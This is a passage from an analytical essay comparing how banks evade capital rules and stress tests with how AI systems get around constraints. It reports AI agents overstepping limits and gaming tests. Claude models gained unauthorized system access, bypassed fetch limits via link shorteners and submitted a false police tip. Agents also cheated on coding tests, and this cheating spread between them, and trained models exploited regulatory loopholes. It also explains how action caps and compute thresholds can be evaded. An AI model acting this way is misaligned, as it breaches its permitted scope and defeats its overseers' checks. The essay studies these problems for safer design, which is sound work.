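Supervisors have discretion for cases like this one, where the written rule had missed a large risk. They could see the losses because the bank disclosed the market value of its securities in its accounts, and its growth was just as visible. In a review led by Barr and published that April, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and that when they did identify problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

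The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted shortcomings in how it managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade the bank for this risk when it collapsed. According to the review, a change in supervisory policy had put examiners under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

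A stress test would probably not have caught the problem either. The bank had grown so fast that it was not due to take part until 2024, and the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. The bank's failure counts against the last step of the argument for discretion, because regulators could see how the bank had responded to the rules and had the power to demand changes, but used that power too late.

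### Preparing for the inspection

Banks can also change what a supervisor sees. In October 2013, the European Central Bank announced that, before taking over supervision in 2014, it would review the quality of banks' assets as they stood at the end of 2013. In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues tracked German banks' securities and loans through the review. After the announcement, banks under review cut back their riskier securities and loans. After the review, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier lending.

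The difference makes sense because a bank can sell a bond and buy a similar one a few months later, but a company that loses its loan may have moved to another bank by then. The review may therefore have reduced some risk permanently. But reviewers saw safer securities portfolios than the banks later held. The same problem arises when an AI system can tell it is being tested.

In the late 2010s, according to Barr, some American banks began buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the stress test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars without the banks having to sell anything. In a real downturn, the contracts would have expired within months, and replacing them would have become prohibitively expensive as the economy got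 worse.

Supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges. No rule had covered them in advance, so this is a success for discretion, though Barr does not say how long it took. The hedges also show that banks could prepare for the stress test without seeing the Federal Reserve's models, because they knew roughly what kind of recession the test would assume.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

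The Federal Reserve used to publish general descriptions of its models but not every detail. Banking trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that it should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for comment. Greenwood and colleagues had warned that discretion might provoke such a challenge. They proposed keeping the details secret before each test and explaining them fully afterward, much as the Federal Reserve's chair explains interest rate decisions to Congress without committing to a rule for the next one.

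It is unclear how unpredictable the stress tests were to begin with. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated across the banks that took part in both. A bank could thus have made a good guess at its losses from the previous year's results. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because a bank's business changes slowly and a sound test should give similar results for similar banks. Arbitrage also requires a bank to predict how the test will treat one new kind of loan, which is harder than predicting total losses. The paper suggests that more varied scenarios would make the tests more informative.

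Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues for disclosure. In remarks reported by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), she criticized the program for "limited transparency", unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. Because the test sets a binding requirement, an error in a hidden model can force a bank to hold billions in extra capital, and the bank has no way to show that the model is wrong. According to regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025), she also argued that regulated firms should face clear and transparent rules.

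Outside scrutiny could also improve the models. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error survived because few people had a reason to look for it, and the Federal Reserve's staff can make mistakes too. But few people have responded to the invitation so far. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments.

The main argument against disclosure is that it shows banks where the test is wrong. Suppose the models understate losses by 5 per 100 lent on one of ten kinds of loan and are right about the rest. If a bank doesn't know this and spreads its lending evenly, the test understates its losses by 0.5 per 100. A bank that knows can move all its lending into that one kind and raise the understatement to 5. If every bank sees the same models, they may all make the same move, turning a small error into a danger to the whole system.

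Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds that public comments would push the models toward lower loss estimates. Banks will object where a model overstates their losses and keep quiet where it understates them. If regulators correct only the errors they hear about, requirements fall even when each correction is justified. He also points out that if disclosure turns out badly, regulators can't make the model details secret again, at least until the models have changed substantially.

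Barr already saw the models becoming more lenient. The 2025 proposal included changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk that would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which gives them a reason to submit more optimistic estimates. He wrote that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

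Before the Great Recession, US regulators also ran stress tests on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Both needed a government rescue in 2008. A study by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, which Barr cites, blames the tests' failure partly on a model whose parameters the regulator never updated. This is evidence against rigid models more than against disclosure, but a regulator that must publish and defend every change to its model will probably make fewer changes.

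### The rules of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1, with Barr dissenting, to seek comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the duty to consult on models covers material changes, and averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public could comment on. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

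Averaging alone could account for a reduction of that size. Each year's average drops the result from two years earlier and adds the new one, so the requirement changes by half the difference between them. If results vary independently from year to year, typical swings are half as large as they would be without averaging. Averaging also makes the requirement respond more slowly to new results. In the mortgage example, raising assumed losses by 5 per 100 would add only 2.5 to the capital requirement in the first year.

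Consultation adds further delay. The Federal Reserve can still respond to arbitrage, but it must usually tell the banks before making any change large enough to matter. Under the 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, a model change counted as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). A change that added losses equal to 5 percent of the balance on one kind of loan would reach the first threshold at any bank where those loans equaled 4 percent of risk-weighted assets.

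The comment period can also give banks time to rearrange their assets. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Cook (2026), a Federal Reserve governor who supported that year's scenarios, warned that the period could give banks "a window to change their answers". In the 2026 cycle, the Federal Reserve published its draft scenarios before the imagined recession's start date, so a bank could have reshuffled its securities to suit them. Measuring banks' assets before publishing the scenarios would prevent this. Banks had less reason to try it that year because the board had frozen their buffers at the previous year's level.

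The Federal Reserve (2026) said it would keep the buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this left requirements at "outdated levels". Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the June 2026 test produced the smallest fall in the banks' total capital since the 2020 reform. Banks might have become safer, but Barr had already complained that changes to the models made that year's test less severe.

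Under the new rules, banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. This makes the test harder to prepare for, because a hedge that pays out in only one of the shocks will help much less. Using the larger loss also errs toward requiring more capital, unlike the cap proposed for market risk models.

Barr would resolve the dispute by separating the test from the capital requirement. Fixed rules would set the buffers high enough to replace what the test now adds. The test could then stay secret and change each year, because its results would no longer directly determine how much capital a bank must hold. In exceptional cases, the Federal Reserve could still order a particular bank to hold more. Cook also wants exploratory scenarios that do not set requirements.

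This resembles Estrella's proposal to keep a bank's own risk estimates separate from its minimum requirement. But a test with no automatic consequence is useful only if supervisors act on what they learn. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had 31 warnings, none of which triggered an automatic consequence.

### The record of discretion

Supervisors' discretion has reduced some arbitrage, as it did with the macro hedges, but it is much harder to show that it does so regularly. Barr credits the stress tests with helping to raise large banks' core capital ratios from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the crisis. But other rules changed over the same years, and a higher ratio is not in itself evidence of lower risk. The comparison of federal and state examiners is better evidence, because it shows that the same bank reports more honestly to a tougher supervisor.

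Evading a supervisor is hard when a bank doesn't know what the supervisor will ask or when. It becomes easy once the bank can prepare, as the German banks did by selling risky securities for a few months. Publishing the models and scenarios in advance makes preparation easier, and more varied scenarios make it harder. Discretion also burdens honest banks, which have to hold spare capital against a judgment they can't predict. Barr sees this spare capital as a benefit because it makes banks safer, and he expects banks to cut it as the tests become more routine.

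Political pressure has weakened discretion in several ways. The Federal Reserve gave up its power to block payouts over poor planning after banks complained, and it opened its models to comment after they sued. Supervision also needs staff, and Barr (2026) wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent and weakened its supervisory practices. Regulators had to hold a public vote and publish their reasons to lower the leverage ratio, but supervision can weaken with much less notice because outsiders rarely know which warnings a smaller staff has failed to issue.

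## How far a bank resembles a capable AI system

Banks have worked around risk weights, internal models, reporting dates and stress tests. How much that history helps in constraining an AI system depends on how closely a bank resembles one. Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, made a similar comparison in the other direction. He treated the European Union's AI Act as if it were an AI system and looked for ways companies could comply with it while defeating its aims. His analysis is conceptual and assumes that rules resemble training objectives.

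### The argument for carrying lessons over

The argument has four premises:

1. The constraint is a proxy, so an agent can satisfy it without avoiding the harm.
2. The agent gains when the constraint binds it less.
3. The agent can search a wide range of actions for ones that satisfy the constraint cheaply.
4. Whoever writes the constraint learns about its gaps more slowly than the agent does.

If all four premises hold, the agent will find and use gaps faster than they can be repaired. None of these premises is specific to finance, so a defense that failed against banks for these reasons should also fail against an AI system that meets all four.

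The comparison with banks is better evidence that a rule will fail on an AI system than that it will work. A rule that banks evaded easily is unlikely to stop an agent that has the same incentive and is better at finding loopholes. But a rule that worked on banks may have worked because bankers fear prosecution, or because it takes months to set up a company, and neither would necessarily constrain an AI system.

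### A measure under pressure

Capital rules use a proxy for risk, and most constraints on AI systems use proxies too. For example, developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes such a proxy too far. They let one large reward model play the part of true human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimized a language model against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the best score, the true score roughly followed this curve:

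True score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. These models are now several generations old, so only the shape of the curve is still of interest. Nobody can draw this curve for a bank, because no regulator has a true risk score to compare with the reported one.

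Some constraints on AI are not proxies. Cutting a machine off from the internet doesn't require estimating how dangerous it is, but someone still has to do it correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet.

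### What the agent gains

A bank's incentive to lower its capital requirement comes from its owners and lasts as long as their losses are limited to their stake. A model's incentive comes from training, which adjusts the model toward whatever behavior scored well, including exploiting loopholes. Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed and it receives no reward for finishing a task, but training can leave it with a strong tendency to finish.

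Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior that fit this account. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though the real-world effects were minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

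The link-shortening cases are the closest to capital arbitrage, because the model presumably satisfied the tool's check while defeating its purpose. Running commands through a software flaw is more like breaking in. Banks that practice arbitrage stay within the rules, so their history is much less useful for understanding an agent that also breaks them.

In another case, nobody stood to gain. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip is marked as spam in the site's records, and it never reached the police.

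More serious behavior occurred in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

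In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal evidence. They seem to have been narrowly pursuing a task, with no wider plan to defeat the people who set it. But when researchers edited one transcript to make the target look less like a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

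The incentive premise therefore holds less strongly for AI systems than for banks. A restriction gives a model an incentive to get around it only when it keeps the model from finishing a task, whereas a bank's owners continually gain from a looser capital rule.

### An experiment with 72 rule systems

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far to a bank facing a regulator. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems and trained language models to score well in them. The paper also cites capital requirement arbitrage as an earlier example of the same problem.

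They based 32 of the systems on real regulations with documented loopholes that authorities later closed, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents. The researchers removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contained loopholes that the researchers had planted, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes into invented worlds. Training then ran in a loop:

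1. The model reads the rules, the scoring table and a list of patches, and writes a group of plans in ordinary language. It cannot see which actions the simulator recognizes or how the simulator works.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and scores the outcome.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank in the group.
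4. The training algorithm adjusts the model toward the plans that earned the most.
5. Each successful loophole becomes a written patch, which joins the list for the next round.

The prompt contained no instruction to find loopholes, but a bonus for beating the record as old loopholes are closed rewards finding new ones. The table compares this training with three search methods that leave the model unchanged. All figures are percentages.

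| Method | Historical loopholes found | Strategies that matched a historical loophole | Planted loopholes found | Same loopholes found in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, with no feedback | 54 | 84 | 44 | 61 |
| Repeated prompts with the growing patch list | 43 | 79 | 46 | 51 |
| Recombining and mutating earlier attempts | 53 | 79 | 52 | 59 |
| Training in the loop | 61 | 91 | 52 | 52 |

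Training gave better results only on the historical rules. The untrained model found more than half of those loopholes by writing many plans, so most of the ability existed before training. Some of it may be memory, because the loopholes and their repairs are public. In the drug patent system, the model's discoveries followed the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, then continued to reforms that Congress has not passed. The search may have retraced the path that companies took, or the model may have read the history. Memory cannot explain everything, since the models also found at least half of the loopholes in the invented worlds.

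The skill carried over to unfamiliar rules. A model trained only on the historical systems did better on the planted loopholes than models trained directly on those loopholes, by more than 15 percentage points at its best. Four other models with the same training found 46 to 52 percent of the historical loopholes.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative items in the scoring table by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the original level the model found most of the historical ones. This is probably because a loophole breaks no written rule and so seldom triggers a penalty. A heavier fine for misreporting would not have stopped the banks' conduits either, because the banks had not misreported anything.

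The other defenses were also weak. Changes to the training process, tested on three systems, reduced the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent at best, and did so by making the model's plans less varied. When asked to review its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. It did well when a plan openly mentioned law or ethics, but badly when the exploit relied on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions interact. Models often refused when asked outright to find loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximize a score.

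The researchers also extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five historical systems. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, between 12 and 65 per system. Many of the later plans reworded the same exploit to look more compliant. Liu and colleagues blame patches that banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. US regulators did the same in 2004 when they kept the distinction between liquidity and credit guarantees. The rule-writer in the experiment responded after every round, faster than any bank regulator could, so a rule-writer can evidently fail even when it responds quickly.

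Patching helped somewhat, though. Scores mostly peaked early and then declined, and the final-round pass rate was zero in four of the five systems. The patches seem to have made loopholes less profitable and valid plans harder to write, which can be easy to miss because the paper emphasizes endless adaptation.

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage. The simulator and its fixed list of actions simplify how institutions work. A language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The list of historical amendments covers only loopholes that regulators noticed. The study left out the leading closed models and agents that use tools, and it did not test human review, formal checking of the rules or monitoring after release. Since stronger models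 than those tested are in wide use, the study probably understates how well current systems can search for loopholes.

### Quick to repair, slow to notice

US bank regulators took five and a half years to withdraw the conduit exemption of July 2004. An AI developer can act much sooner once it knows about a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

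Finding the problem takes longer. One of the four security incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first flagging the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that showed signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip almost twelve weeks after Claude submitted it.

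This inspection is extraordinary by the standards of bank supervision, where the European Central Bank needed five years to complete 200 investigations of banks' models. But Claude reviewed the records of other Claude models, so a shared blind spot would affect both the conduct and the review. Banks that measured their own risk had a similar problem, but they also profited from the errors.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

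Banks learn from one another, and so do AI agents that work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of a language model. Every agent got a programming problem, usually with one test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

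Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated even when the record was empty and they had no example to follow: 30 of 68 did so when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

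Catching cheats had limited effect, because other agents could still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

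Something similar happened with conduits, which began growing rapidly again within months of the regulators' exemption. The whole industry learned from the exemption what regulators would tolerate. But a bank that copies a rival still has to pay lawyers and find investors, while an agent can copy a teammate's cheat in the next round. Developers who test a model only on its own would have seen only the 7 percent figure, not the 94 percent one.

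These results are limited because most of the experiments used a single model, all used programming problems, and in most Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also stopped spreading when the problem changed. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. But in a smaller experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record.

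### Where the two differ

The table lists the main differences and which of the two is easier to constrain in each respect.

| | Bank | AI system | Easier to constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fines, loss of license, personal liability for managers | Falls on the developer, if on anyone | Bank |
| Time needed to use a loophole | Often months | Seconds to hours | Bank |
| Number of agents | A few dozen large banks | As many copies as the hardware can run | Bank |
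| Worst harm | Mostly financial, and capital can absorb part of it | Possibly harm that money cannot undo | Bank |
| Inspection | Accounts, reports and visits | Full transcripts, repeated trials and some view of the model's internals | AI system |
| Changing the agent's aims | Regulators cannot retrain shareholders | Developers can retrain the model | AI system |
| Political resistance | Lobbying and lawsuits | Comes from the developer | Depends on who writes the rule |

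Arbitrage is legal, so the law does little to stop it. The law does keep most banks from falsifying their accounts, and a bank that could do that safely would not need conduits. A model has no career or license to lose, and the October cases included both working around restrictions and exploiting software flaws. Competition has mixed effects on banks, because a rival has reason both to complain about a bank that saves capital and to copy it.

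Speed and copying make an AI system more likely than a bank to find rare loopholes. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uncovers a particular gap. A team at a bank that tries 50 new structures a year has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it that year. A thousand copies of a model making 100 attempts a day each would find it about ten times on the first day. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the real advantage is smaller, but a rule-writer could no longer count on obscurity to keep a gap hidden.

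The difference in the harm they can cause is harder to make up for. Because banks hold capital to absorb losses, a regulator can set a risk weight a little too low and in most years nothing happens. When losses exceed capital, a government can usually pay the rest, at great cost. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, no reserve could reverse the harm, so a constraint against giving such help has far less room for error.

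AI developers can inspect their systems far more easily than regulators can inspect banks. Nobody can run Lehman Brothers again with one fact changed, but Anthropic did roughly that with a model when it edited the transcript. Researchers can also examine the internal activity of some models. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, to recognize when a small open model had permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that had seen a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49. Agents that had seen the same cheat without the label scored 0.35, although the margins of error overlap.

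The table treats the developer as the regulator, which is only partly right. A developer writes many of its model's constraints, but it also earns money from what the model can do. When a government regulates the developer, it is the developer that is in the bank's position. It can choose which tests to run and which results to report, and it can lobby. Lessons about banks' internal risk models and political pressure may apply more directly to AI companies than to the AI systems they build.

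### An agent that need not be an adversary

The argument so far assumes that the agent's aims differ from the rule's purpose. On a more hopeful view, a model could adopt that purpose as its own. Such a model would have no reason to exploit a gap in the rule and might report it. The argument for applying lessons from banks to AI would then fail, however good the model was at finding gaps, because it assumes an incentive to exploit them. Capital regulators have never had this option, because shareholders' aims come from their position rather than from a supervisor's teaching.

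Vaid's experiments give this view some support. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was probably able to cheat, since the record contained a working cheat it could have copied.

But the instructions in those experiments stated the rule and what to do if the task was impossible, so an agent could get a perfect record by following them without understanding the rule's purpose. Vaid also notes that in a separate study, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. And the models that took unintended actions on real websites came from the same developer.

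Explaining the situation to other models helped only partly. With a note in the record that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent in one OpenAI model, but only from 95 to 81 percent in another. A model also has to recognize a loophole before it can decline to use it, and the model that Liu and colleagues trained recognized little more than a third of its own.

Good behavior is hard to interpret in any agent that has not yet been under pressure. Someone who saw only the well-capitalized German banks in Efing's study might have concluded that banks respect the purpose of a capital rule.

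## Which responses carry over to constraints on AI systems

Developers cannot yet tell reliably whether a model's goals match the purpose of a rule, so they need constraints that work even when the two differ. The banking responses differ in how much the regulator has to know. A regulator must know which risk weight is too low in order to raise it, but can apply a leverage ratio knowing only the bank's total assets. AI developers probably know less about which actions are dangerous than bank regulators know about which loans are risky, so they have more to gain from constraints that require little knowledge.

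### Caps and minimum charges

The leverage ratio limited the damage from bad risk weights because it did not use them. The counterpart for an AI agent is a cap that does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk, including the agent's own. A developer might limit the agent to a single folder, $200 of spending a day or 50 actions per task.

An output floor also has a counterpart if the developer gives the agent a risk budget. Each action uses up part of the budget, depending on how dangerous the system estimates it to be. The counterpart is a minimum deduction for every action, however safe the system rates it. Once an action's deduction is at the minimum, a lower risk estimate gains the agent nothing.

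### Illustration: an agent with a risk budget of 10

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, an agent may use up to 10 units of estimated risk, and the developer hopes this will also keep true risk to 10. The agent can repeat two kinds of action as often as its limits allow.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 2 | 0.1 |
| Charge against the budget | 1 | 0.01 |
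| True risk | 1 | 0.5 |

The charge for A is right, but the charge for B is a fiftieth of its true risk. B yields 10 units of value per unit of budget and A yields 2, so the agent prefers B, just as a bank prefers the asset with the highest margin per unit of risk weight.

| Constraint | Actions the agent chooses | Total value | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget only | 1,000 of B | 100 | 500 |
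| Budget and a cap of 50 actions | 9 of A, 41 of B | 22 | about 30 |
| Budget and a minimum charge of 0.25 | 10 of A | 20 | 10 |

The cap makes actions scarce, so the agent first takes as many valuable A actions as its budget allows and fills the remaining places with B. The minimum charge cuts B's yield to 0.4 per unit of budget, so the agent drops B. The developer did not need to know B's true risk, because A and B yield the same at a charge of 0.05 and any minimum above that would have worked. But with a minimum of 0.04, B would still be the better choice, and the agent would take 250 B actions with a true risk of 125.

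The result changes if A's charge is the wrong one. Suppose B's charge of 0.01 is right, and A is still charged 1 but has a true risk of 5. With only the budget, the agent takes 1,000 B actions and true risk is 10, as the developer intended. Adding the cap pushes the agent toward A and raises true risk to about 45. Adding the minimum charge instead raises it to 50. Both rules make small actions with low charges less attractive compared with large ones, which is how the leverage ratio pushed banks toward riskier securities.

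There is still reason to expect caps and minimum charges to help more often than they hurt. True risk cannot exceed the budget multiplied by the largest factor by which any charge is too low. A charge close to zero can be 50 times too low without looking absurd, but people would probably notice an action charged at 1 whose true risk is 50. A developer can also cap A separately. If the agent may take at most 3 A actions and 50 actions in total, true risk is about 27 when B's charge is wrong and 15 when A's is, but the agent achieves only about half as much as with the single cap.

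### What counts as one action

Banks could get around the leverage ratio by changing what counted as exposure, and a cap on an agent's actions has the same weakness. A script that deletes 10,000 files can count as one command. Helper agents can serve the same purpose as a bank's conduits. An agent that starts 20 of them, each with its own cap of 50 actions, can take 1,000 actions through them. A cap is harder to avoid if it counts effects where they reach the outside world, such as payments or messages, and adds them up across all helpers and copies.

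Caps on permissions avoid most of these counting problems, since an agent with no route to the internet cannot reach it in small steps. But someone has to set the caps up correctly, which did not happen in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. A cap also does little if a single permitted action can cause a disaster, even if the agent is limited to fifty actions.

Caps are most burdensome for safe, high-volume work, such as reading thousands of documents. Users who do such work will ask for exemptions, and many will have a good case, as did the banks that wanted Treasuries left out of the leverage ratio. A separate, higher cap for read-only actions would address their complaint without removing the limit.

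### Compute thresholds

Governments have written a coarse limit of this kind into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, from 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

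Computing power has some of the advantages of a plain count of assets. A developer can estimate it before training starts, large amounts are expensive and hard to hide, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model will be. But a developer can get below a threshold with hardly any loss of capability. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold of 10²⁵. With 16 trillion tokens, it needs 0.96 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold.

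A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers much of the large model's ability for far less computation. The preamble to the AI Act counts the computation that produces such training data, but is less clear on whether the large model's own training counts. Or the developer can use less computation in training and let the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it. Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold, even if nobody tries to avoid it. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model just under the threshold would have abilities that once took eight times as much computation.

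Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues from such changes that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain to support fixed thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts most of the limitations but defends computation as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination, with safeguards chosen on other evidence. The banking record supports this narrower use, because a leverage ratio worked best as a backstop alongside a finer measure. The AI Act partly follows this pattern, since the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

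Compute thresholds also face political pressure. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new president revoked it in January 2025, before repeated attempts at evasion could test it.

### Measures that fail in different ways

A bank that must meet both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted requirement can do serious damage only with assets for which both require too little capital. Developers can apply the same idea to reward models by training several and giving each answer the lowest of their scores. A bad answer then gets a high score only if every model overrates it.

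Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a setup like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. When they generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, using an ensemble almost eliminated the eventual fall in the true score. When they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from its original behavior to get this result.

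*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, reported less encouraging results. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had differed from the start of training than when they differed only in the last stage, but language models still learned to exploit errors that every member shared. If the people who rated the training examples tended to prefer answers laid out as lists, all the reward models overvalued lists, and taking the lowest score did not help.

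Shared errors among reward models matter a great deal when an optimizer searches through many answers. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one bad answer in ten. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad answer in 100,000, and a search through 1,000 bad answers will probably not find one. If one bad answer in 20 has a flaw that all five fail to detect, the same search will find about 50.

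So the measures should differ in kind, because five copies of one method protect little better than one. For an agent, a reward model could be combined with a cap on actions, a check of the results and a monitor built by a different company from different data. The strictest result has to apply, which is not the case in the US proposal for market risk.

### Judging what happened

Spain and Portugal kept conduits out because their rule based capital requirements on who would bear the loss, whatever the contract called the guarantee. An equivalent rule for an AI system would restrict the effects of an agent's actions rather than the commands it may use. For example, if a tool blocks websites by checking the address an agent enters, the agent can get around it with a link-shortening service. A tool that checks the page the request finally reaches would also catch shortened links.

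The same principle applies to delegation. A rule that bars an agent from sending data outside the company should treat data sent by its scripts and helper agents as sent by the agent. Rules about form encourage agents to keep looking for loopholes. Liu and colleagues found that each new patch redirected their model toward subtler ones.

This approach fails where nobody can see the outcome in time. A flaw that an agent leaves in a program may not be found until a year later, and some harm is irreversible by the time anyone judges it. Developers can partly solve this by letting the agent act on a copy and examining the result before they apply it to the real system. But whoever examines the result also relies on a measure, which can be wrong, as average loss was in the US accounting rule of 2003.

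Judging outcomes also misses those that nobody thought to measure. Tlaie imagines an AI system for schools that is meant to support broad learning. As priorities shift toward economic results, its operators reprogram it to favor marketable skills. Art and the humanities lose out, although the system meets every regulatory standard. Judging outcomes would reveal this only if someone had tracked those subjects.

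### Tests that the system does not expect

Supervisors had the most success when banks could not prepare for their checks. AI developers can imitate this with unannounced audits and with tests kept out of the model's training. Unlike bank supervisors, they can run thousands of tests a day, change them at will, and keep the questions secret without a legal challenge from the model.

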